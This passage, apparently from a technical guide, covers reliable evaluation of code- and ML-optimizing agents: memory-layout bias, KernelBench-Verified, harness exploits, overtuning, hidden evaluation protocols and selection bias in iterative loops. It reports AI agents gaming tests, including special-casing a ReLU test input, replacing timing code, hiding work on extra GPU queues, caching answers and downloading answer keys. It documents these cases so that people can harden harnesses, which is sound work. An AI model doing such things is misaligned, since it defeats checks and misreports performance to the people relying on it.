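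The cause is where the program's data and instructions sit in memory. The operating system loads the environment variables just before the stack, the area where a program keeps its local variables. Longer environment variables shift the stack, which changes how its data line up with the processor's internal buffers. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing the stack's starting address, and the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment variables to another part of memory. Changing the link order similarly shifts the program's instructions. On a simulated processor, one program's speed depended on whether a heavily used loop fit in a single cache line.

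Nearly any edit an agent makes to a program can shift the surrounding code or data in memory. A useless edit can therefore gain a few percent through lucky alignment, and the agent will keep it. Such a gain is environment-specific overfitting, and may vanish after the next edit or on another processor. For example, the link order that made perlbench fastest on a Pentium 4 did not make it fastest on a Core 2. GPU code can be similarly fragile. Hazy Research's *ThunderKittens 2.0* (2026) reports that Nvidia's assembler can produce meaningfully different instructions from logically identical code, depending on how it is written.

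Using more test programs does not fully solve the problem, since the average speedup over all 12 programs still varied by 7% across 66 set-ups. Mytkowicz and colleagues also surveyed 133 papers from four leading conferences and found that none of those with experiments dealt adequately with this kind of bias, although the median speedup the papers reported was only 10%.

Their remedy was to randomize the set-up. They combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes and ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 resulting set-ups. The average speedup from O3 was 1.007 ± 0.003, a gain of less than 1%. Randomizing can take a lot of machine time. For the whole study, they ran each program 5,940 times, which took 12 days for the slowest program, at 175 seconds per run.

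### KernelBench-Verified

KernelBench asks a language model to replace a PyTorch program with faster kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept 247 of its 250 problems but changed the baseline and the correctness tests. It dropped the other three because the right answer was zero for every input, so a program could return it without calculating anything. In May 2026, the study tested seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Each model made five independent attempts at each problem, and the fastest correct one counted. All the timings came from Nvidia H200 GPUs, one at a time.

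GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× under the original rules to 0.88× under the new ones, so its programs were on average slower than PyTorch. It still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. The other models averaged between 0.47× and 0.80× under the new rules.

The new baseline uses a number format called TF32. PyTorch normally multiplies 32-bit numbers at full precision. In TF32 mode, it rounds them to fewer digits to use the GPU's Tensor Cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. This can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast, with negligible loss of accuracy for running neural networks, and one line of code switches it on. The original benchmark left TF32 off for the PyTorch baseline, but a generated program could switch it on.

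Suppose PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds without TF32 and 4 with it. A generated program that takes 5 milliseconds then scores 1.6× against the old baseline and 0.8× against the new one. Its measured time is right in both cases, so this is neither overfitting nor a measurement exploit, just a comparison with a version that few people would choose to run. (A user who needs full precision should keep the slower baseline, but must then reject candidates that use TF32.)

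The new tests check each program on four versions of the input: the original numbers, and those numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by −1. In most problems the original numbers are random values between 0 and 1. One problem is to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. Its original input is a 4,096 by 393,216 array with no negative numbers. GPT-5.5's program returned any input with exactly these dimensions unchanged and ran an ordinary ReLU kernel on all others. It passed the original test with a speedup of 374×, the highest in the benchmark.

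Simple arithmetic would have exposed this. Lin and colleagues calculate a minimum possible running time for every problem in their benchmark:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

A ReLU kernel that does the full computation has to read about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write the same amount back, which moves 12.9 GB in total. The H200's memory can move 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. For such a kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have to take at least a second.

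Reversing the signs also exposed the shortcut, because the right answer was then zero everywhere. Testing other dimensions would not have exposed it, because the program would have switched to its ordinary kernel. Zhang and colleagues call it deliberate reward hacking, since the program checks for the exact test configuration. By the definitions used here, it is extreme overfitting, because the program returns the right answer very quickly for the test inputs but is useless for any other inputs of that size.

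Other programs failed without any such trick. One calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a well-known formula that loses precision when the two are nearly equal. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 on the tripled ones.

Correctness tests cannot show whether a program's speed depends on its input. One task is to multiply the 32,768 numbers in each row one after another and record every intermediate product. The test numbers lie between 0 and 1, so within about 150 steps the product becomes too small for the number format and is rounded to zero. GPT-5.5's program filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped multiplying once the product reached zero. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Its answers are right for any ordinary numbers, because a product that reaches zero stays there. But on a row whose product never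 reaches zero, it would have to do every multiplication, and much of the speedup would probably disappear. Zhang and colleagues used the altered inputs only to check answers and did all their timing on the original ones, so their tests could not show this.

They measured the effect of the baseline separately from that of the tests. On problems that chain several operations, the TF32 baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the new tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×. On single operations the tests mattered more, cutting the speedup from 1.37× to 1.17× before the baseline cut it to 0.90×. Of the original 250 problems, the baseline alone affected 21.2%, the tests alone 11.6%, and both together 2.4%. A problem counted as affected if at least one of the seven models lost half its speedup or failed a new test, so the shares for any one model are probably smaller.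 Most of GPT-5.5's fall therefore came from the weak baseline, and less of it from overfitting.

The average also depends on which programs count as correct. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations rose from 0.90× to 1.25×, only because many slow programs failed the stricter test and dropped out of the average. A team can avoid this by counting every failure as 1×, since it would keep its old program when the new one fails.

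The models answered each problem in single attempts and never saw a score, so the study does not measure the effect of run length. It also does not show the limit of what models can do. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the chained operations in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the Tensor Cores by default. Agents that can test and revise their work have done better.

### Agents that iterate

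An agent that revises its program hundreds of times has many chances to find a fault in the test harness. Lin and colleagues had a group of agents optimize the SOL-ExecBench problems over several rounds, each building on earlier solutions. Their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for the following reasons.

| What the program did | Property of the harness it relied on | Repair | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
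| Moved work to a second GPU queue or a background thread | The timer covered only the main queue | Forbid extra queues, count threads, and wait for the whole GPU before stopping the timer | Measurement exploit |
| Saved its answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | Inputs had the same memory addresses in every run | Copy the inputs to new addresses each time | Measurement exploit |
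| Skipped the calculation after passing the first check | The harness checked only once | Check repeatedly with random inputs | Measurement exploit |
| Returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the harness compared answers | Any object that behaved like an array could pass | Accept only ordinary, finished arrays | Measurement exploit |
| Replaced the timing function | The program could alter the measuring code | Verify that code before and after each run | Measurement exploit |
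| Calculated with less precise numbers | The permitted error was too large | Tighten the permitted error | Overfitting, if the lost precision matters in use |

The most common reason for rejection was lower precision, with 259 submissions. Another 134 replaced timing functions, 100 used extra queues, and 67 returned saved answers, so at least half of the rejected submissions were measurement exploits.

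Lower precision is harder to judge because it speeds up the program wherever it is used. Lin and colleagues permit it when the result stays within tight error limits, and Zhang and colleagues consider TF32 normal enough to include in the baseline. A team has to decide how much error it can accept before the run, since an agent may introduce as much as the tests allow.

An exploit can also look like an ordinary bug. One submission used a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them. The recording missed the kernel because they used different queues. The first pass filled the output with correct answers, and every later replay did nothing and took almost no time. Lin and colleagues class this as an exploit, but a human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

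Luo and colleagues ran into the saved-answer problem in a longer campaign, where agents used about 1.9 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on three kernels. The harness measured speedups above 1,000× for early versions of one kernel, which was for a part of a language model that sends each token to a few specialized subnetworks. The harness passed the same arrays at the same addresses in every run, and an agent had added a cache that recognized them, so the program returned the stored answer after the first run. They then banned such caches in every agent's instructions and required separate timings with and without stored results wherever a cache would be legitimate. The ban depends on the agents following it. Giving every run new input values at new addresses would make such a cache useless.

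This was a measurement exploit because the harness was supposed to time a calculation but timed a lookup instead. A cache could be a real improvement in a service that often receives the same input more than once, but it would have to compare the contents of inputs rather than their memory addresses, since new data can arrive at an old address.

The final version of this kernel was 92.68 times as fast as the PyTorch reference. In a contest's official evaluation, it was 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a specialist library. The first figure is therefore large mostly because the reference is slow, and the second is the relevant one for somebody who already uses FlashInfer.

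A speedup above 1,000× can also be real. Another kernel in the campaign reached a 1,101× speedup over PyTorch. It selects the 2,048 most relevant tokens of a text, and when a text has 2,048 or fewer, it selects all of them without scoring any. This shortcut gives the right answer for every text that short. In 69 of the 128 test workloads, the shortcut applied to every text, and speedups ranged from 477× to 5,366×. In the other 59, they ranged from 107× to 756×. Speedups for a service that handles mostly long documents should fall in the second range.

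Baronio and colleagues found a less visible fault while training Kevin, their kernel-writing model. KernelBench's harness ran the PyTorch reference first and the tested kernel right after it. The tested kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the reference's correct answers still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output would then pass. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also describes kernels that did nothing at all and passed this way.

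This too is a measurement exploit, because the kernel is timed as if it had done work that it never did. Baronio and colleagues fixed it by running the tested kernel before the reference. A harness can also fill the output memory with an impossible value before each run, which exposes any part the kernel doesn't write to. Such faults are especially harmful in training, because a model rewarded for unfinished work will learn to produce more of it.

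### A measuring procedure

The following steps begin before the agent starts, and the most expensive checks come last, when only a few candidates remain.

1. Choose the baseline. It should be the fastest version that a competent user would run today, at the precision the task requires. Tuning it may take a day, and the reported speedup will usually be smaller.

2. Test the harness itself. Give it an empty program, one that returns its input, and one that repeats its first answer, and make sure it rejects all three. Then time the baseline against itself about twenty times. The results should be close to 1.00×, and their spread shows how small a gain the harness can detect. This takes a few hours to write and minutes to run.

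3. Keep the agent away from the measuring code. Make that code read-only and run every candidate in a separate process. The extra start-up time is usually small, but strict rules can exclude good programs. SOL-ExecBench's ban on extra queues, for example, rules out a legitimate way to run kernels side by side.

4. Check the answers before and after timing, on fresh inputs with different signs and sizes. Four kinds of input mean roughly four times as much checking, although the harness can often store the reference answers and reuse them.

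5. Time the candidate and the baseline in alternation, with warm-up, synchronization, and the cache in the state it will have in use. Include inputs on which a shortcut would not help. With SOL-ExecBench's settings of 10 warm-up and 50 timed runs in each of three trials, a one-millisecond kernel needs about 0.2 seconds per input size, so 16 sizes take about three seconds.

6. Compare the time with the hardware's minimum. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for each task. A result below the minimum calls for an inspection, but is not proof of a fault, because the formula ignores shortcuts that depend on the values in the input.

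7. Rebuild the best few candidates and the baseline with different memory layouts, and report the average and the spread. For a program that runs for ten seconds, 30 layouts of both versions take ten minutes. That would be too slow for every candidate in a long run, but it is cheap for three finalists.

8. Read the code of anything that will go into use. Language models can narrow down the search. Zhang and colleagues had two of them examine the 453 programs that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. The models flagged 48 programs between them but agreed on only six, and a manual review found that two of those six were legitimate. Checking all 48 would take an engineer a day or two, and would still miss any problem that neither model noticed.

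## Keeping data back from an automated machine-learning search

An engineer can time a GPU kernel on fresh random inputs with almost no effort, but checking a machine-learning model takes labelled data (examples with known answers), which is often scarce. Every example a team sets aside for checking is one fewer for training.

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses a type of model and its settings for a data set. To predict which customers will cancel a subscription, for example, it might try 500 combinations of model type, model size and learning rate. It trains each one on part of the data and scores it on another part, the validation set, which serves as the search set. It then returns the combination with the best validation score.

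That combination may not be the best one. Suppose model A is right about 81% of all customers and model B about 80%. In a validation set of 200 customers, they disagree on 20, and A has a 55% chance of being right on each of those. B will then score higher about 25% of the time, and the two will tie another 16% of the time. With 500 candidates, there are many more chances for a slightly worse model to score highest.

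### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how much this costs. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the setting with the best validation score after $t$ tries, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a setting's true error on new data, so that lower is better. Overtuning after $t$ tries is

$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{\lambda' \in \{\lambda_1^*, \dots, \lambda_t^*\}} \text{test}(\lambda').$$

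This is how much worse the current choice is than the best of the choices the search has already held. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement the search ever had in hand:

$$\widetilde{\text{ot}}_t = \frac{\text{ot}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{\lambda' \in \{\lambda_1^*, \dots, \lambda_t^*\}} \text{test}(\lambda')}.$$

Suppose the default setting has a true error of 20%. After 50 tries, the search has selected a setting with a true error of 16%. After 500 tries, it has replaced that setting with one that has a better validation score but a true error of 17%. The overtuning is 1 point and the relative overtuning is 0.25, meaning the search has lost a quarter of its gain. If the final setting had a true error of 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and keeping the default would have been better.

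A search can have a large generalization gap without overtuning. If every candidate's validation score is 5 points too high, the ranking is still right and the search picks the best setting.

Schneider and colleagues calculated relative overtuning from the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried. These figures leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ratio is unstable when the gain is that small. Some of those runs may also have ended below their starting point. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

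Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs, each of which tried 500 random settings, to find out what makes overtuning more likely. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with data sets of 5,000 examples as with data sets of 500. Cross-validation also lowered the odds. In five-fold cross-validation, the software splits the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeating this until it has scored on each part once. Doing the whole procedure five times with different splits cut the odds by 38% compared with a single split, but it requires training 25 models for each setting. CatBoost, a flexible model built from decision trees, had five times the odds of a simple linear model. The odds rose with the number of settings tried but levelled off later in the run.

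Some searches hardly overfit at all. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 tries, and no method needed to stop early. When the search could change only the settings, both curves levelled off at the same time, which suggests that it had run out of better settings. An agent that writes its own programs is much less likely to run out of improvements to find.

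### Agents in Kaggle competitions

The usual test for such agents is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a data set. An agent receives labelled training data and submits predictions for test examples whose labels it never sees. It earns a medal if its submission would have placed high enough among the human entries.

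In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) built AIRA-dojo, a system for running these agents, and gave each one 24 hours and one GPU on 22 of the competitions. Every program an agent wrote estimated its own accuracy, usually by five-fold cross-validation, and these validation scores guided the search. For AIDE, an existing agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising through the day, while the true medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. However, the team's own agents kept improving in runs of up to five days.

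They then let each agent search as usual but picked its final entry by the test score, which is possible only on a benchmark. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For two of the four agents, also using the test score during the search added nothing. For the other two, the final choice accounted for more than 60% of the total difference. So the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted.

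This is an upper limit, because nobody can choose by test score in practice. It is also a little too high, because the best of many test scores has selection bias too. A team can still get some of the benefit by taking several finalists instead of one. When Toledo and colleagues took the three programs with the best validation scores and counted the one with the best test score, performance rose by about 10%.

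### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

Many of the same researchers later built a second system with a different way of scoring programs, which *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) calls Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

Before the search begins, the system randomly splits the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search set and 10% for a selection set. Every candidate and every repeated run uses the same split. The agent sees only the training labels. When it finishes a program, the system runs the program in a separate container (an isolated software environment), scores it on the search set, and gives the agent only the score. The system uses the selection set only after the search ends, to choose which program to enter. That program's score on Kaggle's test set is the result.

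Hiding the labels matters because an agent that can read the validation data may train on it, as agents did in every stress test in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026).

External scoring also guards against bugs in an agent's own scoring code. One agent was predicting which of two chatbots people would prefer. Its program stored the true answers as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels, so the function returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were. A search that relied on this score would never replace that program as its best. This measurement exploit was accidental, and a new data split would not have exposed it.

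To measure the effect of the protocol, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same system without it, letting the agents make their own data splits and report their own scores. Both versions used eight GPUs and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions. Results are percentile ranks, where 100 is first place on the human leaderboard and 0 is last.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
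| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The differences are calculated from the paper's results table. Its text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours. Either way, the effect is large compared with the standard errors of about 4 points, even though the version with the protocol trained on only 80% of the labelled data.

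Without the protocol, running the search on eight GPUs for 72 hours instead of 24 made almost no difference to performance. The percentile rank fell by 0.5 points, well within the standard error, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that performance peaked early and then degraded, but the figures in the table are better described as flat.

Hiding the labels doesn't help if the agent can find the answers elsewhere. The same system worked on 20 research tasks from another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, and beat the best published result on 11 of them. When the researchers read the code, they found integrity problems in five of the 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original data from the internet and built a table of the correct answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

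### Noise or overfitting

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorized data, caused the decline in earlier work. When each program makes its own split, some survive because they get an easy validation set. Under the protocol, test performance kept rising even when the search set that had guided the whole run was also used to choose the final entry. Using the untouched selection set instead made little difference. The researchers argue that test performance would have fallen over time if the agents had been overfitting the search set.

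The results at three hours support them, because the protocol already provided a 16.5-point benefit before the agents had much time to overfit gradually. Most of that benefit must therefore come from guarding against problems that arise early, such as faulty scoring code or lucky splits.

But a rising test score doesn't rule out overfitting, since an agent could gain ten points on the search set and only four on the test set. In Schneider and colleagues' terms, the result is evidence against severe overtuning, but the generalization gap could still be growing. Comparing the two gains, as He and colleagues did for their autoresearch-style loops, would test for overfitting more directly.

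The selection set is also a weak check, because it can only be used to choose among programs the search has already produced. If the best twenty programs all descend from one that exploited a quirk of the search set, they probably all exploit it too, in which case scoring them on fresh data won't turn up one that doesn't.

The protocol changes four things at once: it fixes the split, hides the labels, moves the scoring outside the agent's control and separates the final choice from the search. Only the last change was tested separately. Fixing the split makes comparisons fairer because every candidate is scored on the same examples, but it may make one kind of overfitting easier because the search can adapt to the peculiarities of those examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

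A later study, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), gives some support to the importance of consistency. It measured the selection gap, which is the difference between the entry an agent chose by its own validation score and the best entry it had produced. All runs lasted 24 hours on 29 MLE-bench competitions. The gap was 6.8 percentile points when the agent made a series of independent attempts and 1.9 when it worked in one long session. The researchers suggest that the gap was smaller in the long session because the agent reused the same validation code throughout, which made its scores comparable. These agents reported their own scores, so a small gap does not seem to require hidden labels.

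Another possible explanation is that independent attempts produce more varied programs, so an agent loses more by choosing the wrong one. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran three sessions in parallel on 14 competitions, which raised the gap from 2.8 points to 4.0, and to 9.7 when the sessions could send each other messages. With three sessions and no messages, the best available entry improved by 2.5 points, but the entry finally chosen improved by about half as much.

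*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how quickly AI agents operate a computer, provides the clearest evidence that an agent can overfit without noisy splits. A coding agent searched for a method to predict a model's average score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. It had the results of six models, and the harness tested each method by leaving out one model at a time. Over 34 candidate methods, the prediction error on the left-out models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

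Every method used the same six models and the same recorded results, so lucky splits can't explain this. But the agent could see those results, which AIRA2's protocol would have hidden, and the search set had only six models and the hold-out only one. Together, the studies suggest that inconsistent scoring caused much of the damage on MLE-bench, and that an agent can still overfit badly when its search set is small and visible. A fixed, hidden and externally scored search set is a sensible precaution in both cases, but it does not replace a final hold-out.

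### A hold-out from a later period

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia) describes a search in which the final hold-out data was absent from the agent's workspace. The agent's task was to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of euro-area economic growth into one better prediction. A simple average of the forecasts is known to be hard to beat.

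Shin adapted Karpathy's autoresearch loop and ran Claude Code three times, totaling 661 experiments. The evaluator scored each version of the agent's script on 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the data for the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and then scored the final methods on them. The table gives each method's typical error (the root mean square error) divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

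| | Search set, 2000–2016 | Hold-out, 2017–2025 | Hold-out without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 cut the error by 49% on the search set and by 19% on the hold-out. Run 3 looked better than Run 1 during the search but did worse than the simple average on the hold-out.

Run 3 also seems to be a case of overtuning. An earlier version of its method scored 0.869 on the search set and 1.020 on the hold-out. The agent later blended in a second forecasting method, which improved the search score but worsened the hold-out score. In Run 2, the most important late addition was a correction for recent forecast errors, which also improved the hold-out score. Without it, that score would have been 0.990 instead of 0.811. Shin could not have told from the search scores alone which of these two additions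 to trust.

Thirty-six quarters is a small sample, and the errors in neighbouring quarters are related. Even Run 2 had a one-sided p-value of 0.127, so a method no better than the simple average would do at least this well about one time in eight. Shin also rebuilt the data set from its original sources, with revised growth figures. The results of Runs 1 and 2 hardly changed, but Run 3's went from 1.089 to 0.962, so its apparent failure is uncertain too.

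The held-back data had to come from a later period because the data are ordered in time. If Shin had held back random quarters between 2000 and 2016, the search would have used quarters right next to them. The target was growth over the previous year, so the figures for two successive quarters share three of their four quarterly changes. A method could therefore do well on the held-back quarters because it had been fitted to the adjacent ones. Forecasting methods are also used on the future, and a random split cannot show whether a method still works in new conditions, such as a pandemic.

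The evaluator gave the script only the data from before each forecast date, so no single forecast could use future data. But the agent kept whichever methods did best over all 65 quarters, so its choice of methods depended on data from the whole period.

A language model's training data can undermine even a hold-out from a later period. The model behind Claude Code may have been trained on text about the economy of 2017 to 2025, and could have favoured methods that suit those years. Shin therefore treats the hold-out as a guardrail, not as proof. The safest hold-out is data from after the model was trained, although a team may have to wait for it.

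### Choosing the splits and their sizes

What to hold back depends on the inventory of the test environment. If a model will serve new customers, the hold-out should consist of whole customers, because splitting rows at random would put records from the same customer in both sets. If it will predict the future, the hold-out should be the latest period. When the targets of neighbouring dates overlap, as they did in Shin's data, a gap between the search set and the hold-out removes the overlap. Near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same object, should go in the same set.

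A team needs at least three sets of data: one for training, one for the search and a final hold-out. Statisticians have derived bounds on how misleading a validation set can become with repeated use, but it is simpler to use the final hold-out only once, after every choice has been made. An optional fourth set, used to choose the winner, can't double as the final hold-out because the winner's score on it has selection bias.

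With little data, a separate selection set may do more harm than good. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 118 data sets in which it made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning. Below a few thousand examples, it is usually better to search with repeated cross-validation and set aside only the final hold-out.

The size of the search set depends on how small a difference it has to detect. If two models are about equally accurate and disagree on a share $d$ of examples, the standard error of the difference between their scores on $n$ examples is about

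$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With $d = 10\%$, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points for 200 examples, 1.0 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 4,000. A difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it, so detecting a one-point improvement takes about 4,000 examples, and picking the best of hundreds of candidates takes more.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) used a tool called MIPROv2 to improve a language model's instructions for sorting bank customers' questions by topic. With a selection set of only 16 questions, the scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the chosen programs were 1.6 points worse than the original on held-out questions. Between six and nine candidates had tied for the best score, and the tool kept the first. With 256 questions, the implied gain was 2.5 points and the gain on held-out questions was 0.1. The overstatement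 was smaller with the larger set, but the study had too few runs to establish the difference statistically.

Larger validation sets also reduce the number of candidates the agent can test with the same budget. In *RoboPhD* (2026), a program optimizer called GEPA could try about seven candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. The smaller set gave better test scores in all eight comparisons. A search that tries only seven candidates gains more from new ideas than from precise scores. Precise scores matter more in a search that tries 700, because it has many more chances to pick a candidate that scored well by luck.

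A reasonable compromise is to score every candidate on a moderately sized search set and only the best few on a larger selection set. A team with 50,000 labelled examples and several hundred candidates might use 39,000 examples for training, 2,000 for the search, 4,000 for choosing among the top ten candidates and 5,000 for the final hold-out. Once the team has chosen a winner, it can retrain that program on the 45,000 examples outside the hold-out, which will usually make it a little more accurate, and then test the retrained model on the hold-out.

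## Limiting the number of attempts and the feedback on each

A team that runs an optimization agent decides how many changes the agent may try and what feedback it gets on each one. Both decisions affect how much the team can trust the final score.

### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose an agent tries changes that have no effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. About half will look better than the original program, and the best one can look much better.

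The size of this selection bias depends on the number of changes, $K$. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one error, counted in standard deviations, is below $x$. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that all $K$ are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^K$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest error, so its average is

$$\kappa_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, K \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{K-1} \, dx,$$

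where $\varphi$ is the normal density. A computer gives 1.54 for 10 changes, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 10, 100 and 1,000 useless changes therefore looks about 1.5%, 2.5% and 3.2% better.

The bias keeps growing, but slowly. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda \kappa_K} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \max_k Z_k}\right] \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda Z_k}\right] = K e^{\lambda^2/2},$$

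where $Z_k$ are the errors. Taking logarithms and setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2 \ln K}$ gives $\kappa_K \le \sqrt{2 \ln K}$, which is 3.7 for 1,000 changes. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, includes a closer approximation that comes to 3.27. It also notes that independent errors are the worst case when $K$ is large. Changes that resemble one another tend to have similar errors, which makes the bias smaller.

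Cutting the number of attempts is therefore a weak remedy. Going from 1,000 attempts to 100 removes only 0.7 points of bias and leaves nine tenths of the ideas untested. Averaging four measurements of each change halves the bias. A team that can run 1,000 measurements could test 250 changes four times each, which would give a bias of about 1.4%.

In practice, some changes help and others hurt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* models this by giving the true effects a standard deviation $s$ and the measurement errors a standard deviation $e$. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring of $K$ changes appears to beat the average change by $\kappa_K \sqrt{s^2 + e^2}$, but only a fraction $s^2/(s^2 + e^2)$ of that difference is real. If $s$ is 0.5% and $e$ is 1%, the best-scoring of 100 changes looks 2.8% better than the average one but is only 0.6% better.

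### Measuring the winner again

Measuring the winning change a second time gives a result without selection bias. Suppose change $k$ has a true gain $g_k$ and its first measurement has an error $z_k$. The agent picks the change $w$ with the highest $g_k + z_k$, which favours changes with large positive errors. The second measurement is $g_w + z'_w$, where the new error $z'_w$ averages zero because it played no part in the choice. With 100 useless changes, the winner's first measurement would average 2.5% and its second 0%.

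The team should report the second score alone, because averaging it with the first would keep half the bias. If the team re-measured ten equally good finalists and reported the highest new score, that score would again be about 1.5% too high.

One new measurement is still noisy. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, use a standard formula for the number of measurements needed. Applied to two fixed programs, it requires

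$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\Delta}\right)^2 \sigma^2 \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

measurements of each to detect a true difference $\Delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. When $\sigma$ is 1%, confirming a 1% gain takes 16 measurements of each program, and confirming a 0.5% gain takes 63.

The new error must also be independent of the old one. If a model did well because 200 test questions happened to suit it, running it on the same 200 questions will repeat that luck, so the team needs new questions.

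### How a keep-if-better loop accumulates luck

Many loops store the best score so far and accept any change that beats it. When all the versions are equally good, the $i$-th measurement has a $1/i$ chance of being the highest yet. After one measurement of the original program and 1,000 useless changes, the expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{1001} \approx 6.5.$$

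The log would show six or seven improvements and a total gain of about 3.2%, none of it real. A stored score that was high by luck is also hard to beat, so it can block later changes that would help. *The Winner's Curse* calls this lock-in.

Other loops measure the current version again in every round, which removes the barrier but lets a useless change pass half the time. The difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 1.4%, so the useless changes that are accepted appear to gain 1.1% on average. After 20 useless changes, the log would list about ten improvements that add up to 11%.

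Harmful changes also get through. If a change makes the program 1% worse and the comparison has an error of 1%, the change passes 16% of the time, and when it passes, it looks about 0.5% better. If most proposals are slightly harmful, the program can get steadily worse while every accepted change looks like a gain.

Zeng and colleagues measured this in 16 runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two tools that rewrite the text guiding a coding agent. During the search, the tools scored each version once per task on Terminal-Bench. The researchers then ran every version eight more times on the same tasks. Versions that had appeared to gain 6.9 to 9.0 points during the search showed changes of between +0.4 and −3.2 points in the reruns. In a separate test, choosing between two versions based on a single run identified the better one only 49.7% of the time.

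A larger search set reduces overfitting. In the main experiment of *The Winner's Curse*, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions and solving maths problems. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 reused test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Stricter rules for accepting changes are another option. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that all build on one current best program, so a wrongly accepted change affects all later work. The system immediately accepts a gain of more than two standard deviations. It tests any smaller gain again with a new seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. If the current best has an accurate score, a useless change still has a 26% chance of acceptance, compared with 50% when accepting any gain from a single run.

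Strict acceptance rules also reject real gains. In *The Winner's Curse*, two models ended 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on one question-sorting task when the loops accepted only statistically significant improvements than when they kept any change that scored higher. None of the rules the paper tested reliably improved the final result.

It may be better to leave the loop unchanged and measure its total gain on separate data. In the same study, scoring the original and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so a few hundred questions would be safer.

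### Confirming records in the nanoGPT runs

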